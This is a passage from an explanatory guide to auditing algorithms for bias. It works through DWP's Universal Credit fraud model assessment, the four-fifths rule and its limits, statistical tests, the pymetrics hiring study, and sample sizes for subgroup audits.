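| Frauds found | 40 + 240 = 280 | 120 + 80 = 200 |
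| Precision | 70% | 50% |

The agency used one threshold for both groups, and more of the older claimants were just above it. This could explain the lower precision for older claimants without any bias against them.

Now suppose the agency does become biased against the young. It also checks 100 younger claimants with a 20% chance of fraud, but not older claimants with the same risk. It finds 20 more frauds, and precision for the young falls to 300 out of 500, or 60%. That is still higher than the 50% for the old, so the test still identifies the old as the victims.

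Statisticians call this problem **infra-marginality**. A double standard affects people near the threshold, while the test averages over everyone above it, including people any agency would check. An auditor with access to the scores can avoid the problem by comparing people with similar scores, as a calibration chart does. That comparison is much harder when people make the decisions and don't record their estimates of risk.

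### The Universal Credit assessment

DWP's assessment of its Universal Credit advances model, published in July 2025, essentially combines an outcome test with a comparison of referral rates. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had earlier concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning" (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*), and DWP then promised to publish its analysis.

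The assessment covers requests for an advance that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. Where someone had made several, DWP picked one at random. It then calculated two ratios for each group, using the largest group as the comparison:

- **Risking disparity** is the group's referral rate divided by the comparison group's.
- **Outcome disparity** is the share of the group's referrals that were correct, divided by the same share for the comparison group.

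DWP called a ratio "notable" if it fell outside 0.80 to 1.25, a range it took from the four-fifths rule (1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8).

DWP required a response rate of at least 70%, which its optional equality questions did not meet, so the only characteristic it tested that it considered protected was age, which it calculated from dates of birth. It also tested nationality, illness and whether the claim came from a couple, and stated that none of these was protected. But the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race, which is a protected characteristic.

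| Group | Comparison group | Referral rate ratio | Correct referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
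| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The ratio of 49.24 comes from a group that made up 0.1% of the data, and DWP advises treating it with caution. All the ratios except 0.97 differ from 1 by more than chance would explain.

DWP compared how often the model referred each group with how often those referrals were correct. When both ratios were higher for a group, DWP took this as a sign that the model was reflecting actual differences in fraud. This is a fair reading for people aged 16 to 24. For people aged 45 and over, one ratio was higher and the other lower, and DWP admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

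The rule works badly for couples. DWP counted their result as good because both ratios were below 1, even though referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people, a worse result than for people aged 55 to 65. If half of the referrals of single people were correct, then only 12% of the referrals of couples were, and the model wrongly referred couples' requests about 1.5 times as often as single people's, even though it referred couples' requests less often overall.

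Infra-marginality might explain the low precision for couples and older people, if many of their requests scored just above the threshold. DWP could check this by comparing requests with the same score, but the assessment has no results by score.

### What equal precision means for an honest foreign claimant

For non-UK nationals, the outcome test finds almost nothing wrong, but precision doesn't measure an honest claimant's risk of being referred.

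Suppose the model refers 2% of UK nationals' requests and half of the referrals are correct. It then refers 1,000 legitimate requests for every 100,000 that UK nationals make. Under DWP's two ratios, it refers about 2,340 legitimate requests for every 100,000 that non-UK nationals make. DWP does not publish the real percentages, but as long as fraud is rare in both groups, an honest non-UK national is at least roughly 2.3 times as likely to be referred as an honest UK national. The risk could be equal only if more than half of all UK nationals' requests were fraudulent.

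This could happen without any double standard, since equal precision and unequal base rates tend to produce unequal false positive rates. But that defence holds only if fraud is more common among requests from non-UK nationals, and the evidence for this is a label with all three faults. A referral counts as correct if an official refused the advance, but a refusal doesn't prove fraud. The officials don't see the model's score, but they may have their own prejudices. If 18% of their refusals of non-UK nationals were wrong, and none of their refusals of UK nationals were, the true ratio would be 0.80 rather than 0.97, at the edge of DWP's band. The training data also included past fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, so earlier officials' suspicions may have influenced the model's scores.

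DWP offers another explanation for the gaps. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble legitimate ones from a particular group even if no one in that group has committed fraud. This may well be true, but it means that honest people in the group come under suspicion because fraudulent requests look like theirs.

### Is "minimal concern" justified?

Big Brother Watch calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained disparities. It treats nationality and reported illness as proxies for ethnicity and disability, which DWP expressly warns against. It also overstates its case by counting every gap as bias, because an accurate model might produce the higher referral rate and higher precision seen for younger claimants. Its criticism is stronger for older claimants, whom the model refers more often and less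 accurately. UKAuthority reports that DWP was already running weekly fairness checks after some evidence of bias towards older claimants.

DWP's defence relies partly on the short delay for legitimate claimants, a median of one day. Up to half of these claimants may have waited longer, and DWP does not break the figure down by group. The figure also covers only approved requests, so it leaves out any honest claimant whom an official wrongly refused, and her case counts as a success for the model. She can appeal or apply again, but in the meantime she has no advance, and people ask for one because they can't pay their bills.

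*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a different objection from Amnesty International, which told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The 70% rule sensibly guards against misleading figures, but it means the model runs without any test for sex, disability or ethnicity. DWP could survey a sample of referred claimants, or have a statistics office link the records, as the Dutch did. Instead, it tested one protected characteristic and found that the model performed poorly on it. That evidence does not support DWP's report of minimal concerns about discrimination as a whole.

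DWP may already have some of the data it needs. It sends officials a random sample of requests that the model considered low risk, combined "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. It reports that the model's referrals are 2.9 times as likely to be correct as requests in this combined sample. If the sample were half high-risk and half low-risk, and DWP just counted the refusals, the ratio could never exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would contain half as much fraud as a set of referrals the size of the whole sample. DWP must therefore have reweighted the sample or taken the same fraction of each kind of request.

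If the sample does represent all requests, a model that is 2.9 times as good as chance catches a share of the fraud equal to 2.9 times the share of requests it refers. If it referred 5% of requests, for example, it would catch 14.5% of the fraud and miss the rest. DWP doesn't publish the share it refers. It says the random sample is partly for monitoring missed fraud, but the assessment contains no false negative rate, overall or for any group.

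### What has happened since

In December 2025 Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee that the department had no formal random enquiry programme to measure what proportion of advance requests were fraudulent (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). He said it inferred the level from its wider fraud statistics instead. The estimate for 2024-25 was between nothing and £60 million. DWP does know how to do this kind of sampling, and the National Audit Office reports that the department directly measures fraud and error in five or six whole benefits each year.

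Schofield also put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials refused. An earlier estimate, in the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, was £4.4 million since May 2022. Advances came to about £800 million in 2024-25 alone. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that such small savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. Any mistaken refusals would reduce those savings and add to the harm.

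The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, visited DWP and held discussions partly about classified material before closing its inquiry in August 2026. It was satisfied that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor, and that EU citizens are at no increased risk of disadvantage. The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because a model can disadvantage a group without using nationality or origin. The Dutch student-grant formula did not use origin, but it still classed students of non-European background as high risk twice as often in 2014. DWP's published ratio of 2.27 covers all non-UK nationals, so EU citizens may have fared better than other non-UK nationals, but outsiders cannot check this because the evidence is secret.

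In July 2025 DWP promised to retrain the model and measure the gaps again. In April 2026 Trendall reported that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP's permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

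In October, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and requested referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally true, because the advances model refers requests for an advance to an official, who decides on payment. By November, DWP was testing another model, which chooses existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). As with the advances model, DWP says that staff will make all the decisions.

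## When does a difference in decisions count as adverse impact?

An auditor who distrusts an agency's fraud records can still compare its decisions across groups, because calculating a selection rate doesn't require knowing who committed fraud. In the invented fraud check, the system leaves alone 88% of group A's claims and 76% of group B's. This gap counts as adverse impact if it is substantial and unlikely to be due to chance. Statisticians have standard tests for chance, but there is no agreed way to decide what counts as substantial.

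### Choosing the decision and the stage

The auditor first chooses which decision to compare and at which stage of the process. The auditor then calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the comparison group's. Finally, the auditor uses a statistical test to check whether chance could plausibly explain the gap, and judges whether the gap is large enough to matter.

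The choice of stage can change the result. Suppose officials check every claim that the invented system flags and stop payment on 240 claims in each group. The agency pays all the others.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System leaves the claim alone | 7,040 of 8,000 (88%) | 1,520 of 2,000 (76%) | 0.86 |
| Official approves a flagged claim | 720 of 960 (75%) | 240 of 480 (50%) | 0.67 |
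| Agency pays in the end | 7,760 of 8,000 (97%) | 1,760 of 2,000 (88%) | 0.91 |

The ratio for the officials' decisions is well below four-fifths, even though the overall ratio is comfortably above it. An auditor who compared only overall payment rates would miss this, because most claims in both groups never reached an official, and including those claims moves the overall ratio closer to 1.

The EEOC (1978) and three other US agencies adopted a "bottom line" policy in their guidelines for employers. If the whole selection process for a job had no adverse impact, they would usually take no action over individual stages. They made exceptions, for example for height requirements that courts had already found irrelevant to similar jobs. The policy saves an enforcement agency a lot of work, but an auditor who wants to know where a process goes wrong has to look at every stage.

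### The four-fifths rule and its exceptions

The same guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. If a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, this will "generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact". A higher ratio generally will not be, so group B's ratio of 0.86 at the flagging stage passes.

The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. A smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged people in one group from applying. A larger gap may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. For example, suppose an employer hires half of its male applicants each year.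 It hires 20 of 40 female applicants one year and, after advertising widely to women, 30 of 100 the next. The impact ratio for women falls from 1 to 0.6, even though the employer hired ten more of them.

When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same test at similar employers. If an employer keeps no records and employs unusually few people from a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

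The 80% figure has no deep justification. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced it to Californian guidance from 1972 and found no official explanation. According to one account of the meeting where it originated, some people wanted 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. They also wanted a check that officials could do without statistical training. When the federal agencies adopted the rule, the EEOC was facing up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to find the serious ones. The agencies said in 1979 that they did not intend the rule as a legal definition. The EEOC has now sent a proposal to rescind the federal guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

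### Could chance explain the gap?

For large groups, auditors usually use the two-sample z-test. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the groups, and p for the selection rate of both groups combined. Then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The top of the fraction is the gap. The bottom is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce if the system treated both groups alike. In the invented fraud check, the system leaves alone 8,560 of 10,000 claims, so p is 0.856 and

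z = (0.88 − 0.76) / √(0.856 × 0.144 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)) = 0.12 / 0.00878 = 13.7

If the system treated the groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. Social scientists commonly treat a result beyond those limits as statistically significant. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in a 2014 case about drug tests at the Boston Police Department that most US federal courts do the same. The z here is 13.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

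The p-value is the probability that a system with no real difference between groups would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. In *Disparate Statistics*, a 2017 law review article, Kevin Tobia warns against the common mistake of reading a p-value of 5% as a 5% chance that the gap is an accident.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. In the Boston case, the police department objected to combining eight years of results, since many of the same officers had taken the test every year. The department barely developed this argument, so the court did not settle it.

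The z-test is an approximation that works poorly for small samples. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares two firms that both hire 30% of men and 20% of women, an impact ratio of 0.67. The larger firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the smaller one hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The gap is stronger evidence of a real difference at the larger firm, though even there z is only 1.63.

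For the smaller firm, an auditor would use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability by counting possible outcomes instead of approximating it. There are 15,504 ways to draw five names from a hat containing the names of all 20 applicants.

| Men and women drawn | Possible draws | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2, or 2 and 3 | 10,800 | 100% |
| 4 and 1, or 1 and 4 | 4,200 | 30% |
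| 5 and 0, or 0 and 5 | 504 | 3% |

The firm's three men and two women are the most even split possible with five hires, so Fisher's test finds no evidence of a difference. The four-fifths rule would still flag the firm however it split the hires, because the ratio could never exceed 0.67. Fisher's test would give a significant result at the 5% level only if all five hires were the same sex, so it would miss a fairly strong preference for men.

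Statistical tests can disagree about borderline cases. In Tobia's example of 100 job applicants taking a drug test, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 4.9%, while the chi-squared test, which is equivalent to the z-test for two groups, gives 7.9%. An auditor should therefore choose the statistical test before seeing the results.

### The same flags, described two ways

So far, we have treated leaving a claim alone as the favourable decision in the fraud check. The agency's critics would more naturally compare how often it flags claims from each group.

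| | Left alone | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 88% | 12% |
| Group B | 76% | 24% |
| Group B's rate divided by group A's | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| Gap in percentage points | 12 | 12 |
| Size of z | 13.7 | 13.7 |

The left side compares the rates at which people in each group are not flagged, and the agency passes the four-fifths rule. The right side compares flag rates for the same decisions, and the agency flags group B twice as often. The gap in percentage points and the z-test are the same either way, so they give no reason to prefer one description.

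The choice between comparing rates of harmful decisions and comparing rates of favorable ones matters most when harmful decisions are rare. If the system flags 12% of group A's claims, it can flag up to 29.6% of group B's before the ratio of their unflagged shares falls below 0.8. If it flags only 2% of group A's claims, it can flag up to 21.6% of group B's, more than ten times the rate, before the ratio falls below 0.8. DWP's ratio of 2.80 for people aged 55 to 65 compares referral rates. If those rates were, for example, 5.6% and 2%, the ratio of the shares not referred would be 0.96.

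In the Boston case, the choice between comparing pass rates and failure rates affected the result. Black officers had sued over a drug test that used hair samples. The trial judge compared pass rates, and Black officers' rate was at least 97% of white officers' rate. The plaintiffs wanted to compare failure rates, but the judge replied that this "eludes the point" of a rule about selection. Califano and Kappelman (2012), two lawyers who wrote about the ruling for employers, concluded that looking at the same data differently "may yield a more favorable outcome".

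The First Circuit reversed the ruling. It imagined a police force with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that adopts a policy and fires 90 Black officers and no white ones under it. The force keeps 82% of its Black officers and 100% of its white ones, so it passes the four-fifths rule.

Comparing firing rates would catch this policy. But as the court pointed out, a force that fired a single Black officer and nobody else would also fail the comparison, because the white rate would be zero. That force would pass a test for chance, since an officer picked at random from its 1,700 would be Black 29% of the time.

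For a rare and harmful decision such as a fraud check, comparing groups' rates of harm is usually more informative than comparing their rates of avoiding it, as long as the auditor also tests whether the difference could be due to chance. The auditor should publish the counts too, so that readers can calculate the other ratio.

### Ratios, differences and numbers of people

Even when everyone agrees which outcome is favourable, ratios and differences can rank two systems in opposite orders. Raghavan and Kim compare a selective employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with a less selective one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, while the second passes with 0.81. But for every 1,000 Black applicants, equal rates would mean five more hires at the first employer and 170 more at the second.

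The rule thus allows larger gaps when selection rates are higher. Tobia points out that if an employer hires 20% of the favoured group, it can hire as few as 16% of another group and still pass, a gap of four percentage points. If it hires 95% of the favoured group, it can hire as few as 76% of the other, a gap of 19 points.

The ratio between two groups' selection rates can reveal a large disadvantage even when the difference between the rates is small. If an employer hires 2% of applicants from one group and 1.5% from another, the difference is only half a percentage point, but applicants from the disadvantaged group are a quarter less likely to get the job. If all employers in the field hired at these rates, those applicants would have to apply for a third more jobs to expect the same number of offers.

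It often helps to report the shortfall as well, which is how many more people in a group would have received the favourable decision at the comparison group's rate. For group B, this is 2,000 × (88% − 76%), or 240 claims. The number is easy to understand and reflects both the gap and the size of the group.

### Does a small but certain gap count?

Statistical tests can detect smaller gaps as the data grow. With the invented agency's 10,000 claims, a gap of about 1.7 percentage points would be significant. With a million claims, divided between the groups in the same proportions, 0.17 points would be enough. If any significant gap counted as adverse impact, very large organisations would find adverse impact hard to avoid.

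US appeals courts disagree about whether a gap also has to be large. By one count that Tobia cites, three had rejected this requirement by 2017 and six had accepted it, although he thinks the disagreement may be narrower. Some of the confusion arises because judges use "practical significance" to mean both the size of a gap and how much confidence the evidence deserves. A court that dismisses a gap because it involves only five applicants is concerned about confidence. The Fifth Circuit was concerned with size when it dismissed a gap of 4.5 percentage points as trivial in a case where 95% of applicants succeeded.

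The First Circuit took the arguments for a minimum size seriously. If a coin lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million flips, its difference from a fair coin is statistically significant but amounts to only one flip in a thousand. Very small gaps are unlikely to reveal hidden prejudice, and it is hard to be confident that a different practice would shrink them. Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the four-fifths rule requires should also be practically as well as statistically significant.

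The court rejected a requirement to show practical significance, mainly because it knew of no accepted way to measure it. Without one, judges would have to decide by instinct, and employers could not predict the result. In the Boston case, the gap over eight years was more than seven standard deviations from what chance would produce, and the court refused to let the four-fifths rule override that evidence.

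Tobia agrees and adds an argument from the statute, which requires that a practice cause a disparate impact but doesn't require that the impact be large. He thinks size should matter later in a case, when the employer tries to justify the practice.

The predictability argument seems strongest to me for courts, but it has less force for an auditor, who does not have to give a yes-or-no verdict.

An audit can report the gap, the result of the test for chance and the number of people affected, and let readers judge whether the difference counts as adverse impact. Even the gap of 0.17 percentage points would mean about 340 extra flags among group B's 200,000 claims.

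### What pooling hid at pymetrics

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of adverse impact in hiring software, shows that measured adverse impact depends heavily on which decisions the auditor combines. The study uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

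Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Employers received an average of 2,404 applications per position, so they probably rejected, without review, most applicants whom pymetrics did not recommend.

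The researchers first pooled all the applications from people who had stated their race. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, so pymetrics passed the four-fifths rule.

They then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, with a correction for running so many tests.

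| Group | Positions tested | Share with adverse impact | Share without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| White applicants | 877 | 0.5% | 1.9% |

The result for Hispanic applicants is a useful check on the method. The data included about as many Hispanic applicants as Black applicants, so if small numbers alone had produced the 10.6%, the figure for Hispanic applicants should have been similar.

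Positions with adverse impact received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all applications from that group, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. For Asian applicants, the figures were 14.7% of applications and 18.5% of applicants. If the models had recommended both groups in those positions at the same rate as the group recommended most often, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

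One way pooling can hide such gaps is by letting opposite gaps cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The average looks fair, even though the tool disadvantages Black applicants who want to work in finance.

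The other is that groups apply for different jobs. In this invented example, the tool disadvantages Black applicants for both jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 540 of 900 (60%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 280 of 700 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 1.10 |

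Black applicants have the higher overall rate only because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get. Pooling the jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job, if one group mostly applies for the job that is harder to get.

Combining similar jobs still hid adverse impact in individual positions. For computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, but 16.7% of the positions tested showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job because they are meant to identify discrimination by a particular employer. The official example for New York City's audit law appears to pool data from several employers.

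Analyzing each position separately leaves fewer applicants in each comparison, so chance affects the results more. A sensible auditor would report both the separate and the combined results, as this study did.

### People whom every model rejected

Impact ratios, even for single positions, do not show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from pymetrics. If rejections had been independent across positions and occurred at the data's average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

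The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants ignored by every company was close to what it would be if the companies had decided independently. The difference is probably due to the shared vendor, since pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days and sometimes used the same model for several employers. But the comparison is not exact, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured calls from employers.

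Applying to more positions would lower a person's risk of being rejected everywhere. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But to bring that risk below 0.1%, people would have to apply to about 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### What the study could not measure

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers expect they undercounted adverse impact as a result, because they had to leave out positions with too few answers. This is plausible for the total number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if employers that allowed the question differed from those that did not.

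The researchers also had no measure of applicants' ability or later performance at work, so they can't tell whether the models rejected people who would have done the job well, or whether another model would have served the employer equally well with a smaller gap. They did not see whom employers hired. Other vendors' software may behave differently. Many of the applicants lived in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no official role.

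### How pymetrics had passed before

Two earlier studies had found no such problem. In one, pymetrics' own researchers compared selection rates across all applications and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues got much the same result when they pooled the data, so the two teams disagree about the method rather than the numbers.

The other was an audit that pymetrics paid for. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the company's source code and data in 2021. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but according to the paper they did not materially write or change the audit's methods or results.

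The auditors checked whether pymetrics tested its models as it claimed. Before releasing a model, the company ran it on a set of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group. If the impact ratio was below 0.8, pymetrics tried other combinations of game results, and if no combination passed, it abandoned the model. The auditors found that the software followed this procedure and had reasonable safeguards against mistakes and cheating.

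Despite that finding, adverse impact could still occur later. The past players came from the company's whole database, while the people who apply for a particular job may be quite different. Wilson and colleagues deliberately left out what happened after release, although pymetrics said it kept testing its models on real applicants. The target of 0.8 also left little room for error. If a model recommends 50% of one group and 41% of another in testing, it passes with a ratio of 0.82. If the second rate is 39% among real applicants, the ratio is 0.78 and the model fails.

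### A rule of thumb as a design target

Raghavan and Kim object to using the four-fifths rule as a constraint when choosing a model. The agencies wanted a quick way to pick out practices that deserved a closer look. Developers instead use the rule to choose the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8, and they may stop looking for the cause of the gap once a model passes.

A model can pass without being any good. One that picks applicants at random will have roughly equal selection rates, and so can one that predicts well for men and badly for women. Developers can also make a model pass without improving it:

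- They can add well-qualified people from the disadvantaged group to the test data.
- They can test on a small dataset, so that a gap is less likely to be statistically significant.
- They can choose a threshold where the selection rates happen to match, even if one group is mostly at the bottom of the list of those selected.

Some tools have no obvious applicant pool to test. If software searches a website for the ten best candidates, the comparison could include everyone on the site or only people in the same industry, and that choice may determine whether the audit finds adverse impact.

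Watkins and Chen criticise the spread of the four-fifths rule beyond employment. Popular fairness software calculates the ratio for any dataset and labels the result "disparate impact", although that legal claim also requires evidence that a particular practice caused the gap, and the defendant may then justify the practice. US fair-lending regulations do not use the rule, and the Justice Department warns in its manual on discrimination in federally funded programmes that the rule does not suit every disparity. DWP based the limits in its assessment on the rule, although it is a British benefits agency and not an American employer choosing between applicants.

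The best argument for the rule is that people can monitor many organisations with one simple test. Bommasani and colleagues could compare hundreds of positions because the same calculation worked for all of them. The First Circuit refused to treat the rule as proof, but accepted that it could help agencies decide what to investigate and help employers who don't want to do a fuller analysis. Comparing selection rates also avoids relying on biased labels, and it can push companies to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

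Raghavan and Kim would therefore keep these comparisons but add others. Before release, a developer usually has outcomes for the people in its training data, so it can also report the model's accuracy for each group and whether the scores are calibrated. They would not let a company use a passed audit as a defence in court, because that would reward companies for choosing data on which their models look fair.

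## When can a measured gap between groups be trusted?

Suppose an employer's system selects 50% of applicants from each of two groups in the long run, and an auditor looks at 40 applicants from each. By chance alone, one group's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's in about 3 of 10 such audits. With 400 applicants from each group, this would happen in less than 1 of 500 audits.

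The z-test checks whether chance could explain a gap, but it doesn't tell the auditor how large or small the true gap might be.

### Confidence intervals

A 95% **confidence interval** is a range produced by a method that captures the true figure in 95% of repeated samples. For a rate p among n people, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the employer selects 20 of 40 people from the first group and 15 of 40 from the second, the intervals for their selection rates are 35% to 65% and 22% to 53%. Two intervals can overlap, as these do, even when the gap is statistically significant, so the overlap doesn't show that there is no real difference. The auditor needs an interval for the comparison itself.

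The impact ratio here is 37.5 / 50, or 0.75. A ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its interval is lopsided. Write x₁ and x₂ for the numbers selected and n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the groups. The auditor divides the ratio by the following factor to get the lower limit, and multiplies by it to get the upper one:

exp(1.96 × √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂))

The factor is 1.66, which gives an interval of 0.45 to 1.24. The system might select the second group less than half as often as the first, or it might favour it. The invented fraud check has thousands of claims, so the same formula gives a much narrower interval. Honest claimants in group B are 2.25 times as likely to be flagged as those in group A, with an interval of 1.95 to 2.60.

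These approximations are unreliable in very small groups. If the system flags none of 10 honest claimants, the first formula gives a rate of 0% with no margin of error, which wrongly implies certainty. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26%, the rate at which the system would still flag none of 10 claimants 5% of the time.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) uses simulations to examine how reliable subgroup measurements are in clinical audits. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91.4% of the time in groups of 10 patients, and close to 95% of the time in groups of about 50 or more. The test for a gap was much less reliable, reporting a gap 60.6% of the time in groups of 25 patients where none existed.

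### How many people an audit needs

The **power** of a test is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size. Auditors often aim for 80%. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To distinguish a false positive rate of 10% from one of 15%, the auditor needs

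n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = 682

or about 680 people without the predicted outcome in each group. Halving the gap, to 10% against 12.5%, raises the number to about 2,500.

If one group makes up 2% of honest claimants, a random sample needs about 20,000 honest claimants, of whom about 400 would be from that group. This is fewer than the 680 needed from each group when the two samples are the same size, because the other group's sample would be so large that its estimated rate would be almost exact. An auditor who knows everyone's group can instead draw 680 records from each, or 1,360 in all, as long as the small group has that many.

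The invented agency has only 8,800 honest claimants, so a group that makes up 2% of them has 176 members. If the system wrongly flags 10% of everyone else and 15% of this group, the audit will miss the gap about half the time. **Failing to find a gap is therefore not evidence that there is no gap.** With 176 people, the smallest gap the audit can reliably detect, called the minimum detectable effect, is about 10% against 18%.

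Roy and colleagues calculated this figure for every characteristic in KAISEN, their audit of clinical risk models. They used artificial patients, so the results show how the audit performs, not how hospitals treat people. For each of 16 diseases, they found the largest gap between any two groups in the share of sick patients flagged, did the same for healthy patients, and took the larger of the two gaps.

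| Characteristic | Average gap, in points | Sick patients in the smallest group | Minimum detectable gap, in points | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 | 112 | 17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was statistically significant less often, because the smallest racial group had so few sick patients. For age, the audit found no significant gap in any disease. But it could not reliably have detected an age gap three times as large as the one it measured, so this result doesn't show that the models treated age groups alike.

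By this standard, 12 of the 15 characteristics had too few patients for the gap that the audit measured. The minimum is only a rough guide, though. The gap by disability was below its minimum and still significant for every disease. The formula is cautious because it treats both groups as if they were as small as the smallest one. Some combinations of income and race contained less than one sick patient on average, and the formula gave a minimum detectable gap of 298 percentage points, even though no gap can exceed 100.

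### The price of a guarantee for a small group

Besides testing for a gap, a regulator may want assurance that a system's failure rate for a particular group is below a limit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) calculates how many cases this requires. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the regulator accepts at most a 2.5% chance of approving the system when the group's true failure rate is at or above that limit. The regulator also wants at least an 80% chance of approving it when the true rate is 2%. The audit then needs 312 cases from the group, and the system passes if no more than 8 of them are failures.

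If a group makes up a share m of all cases, a random sample of n cases contains n × m from the group on average. To get 312 cases from the group, the audit therefore needs a sample of 312 / m cases, which is 31,200 for a group that makes up 1% of the population.

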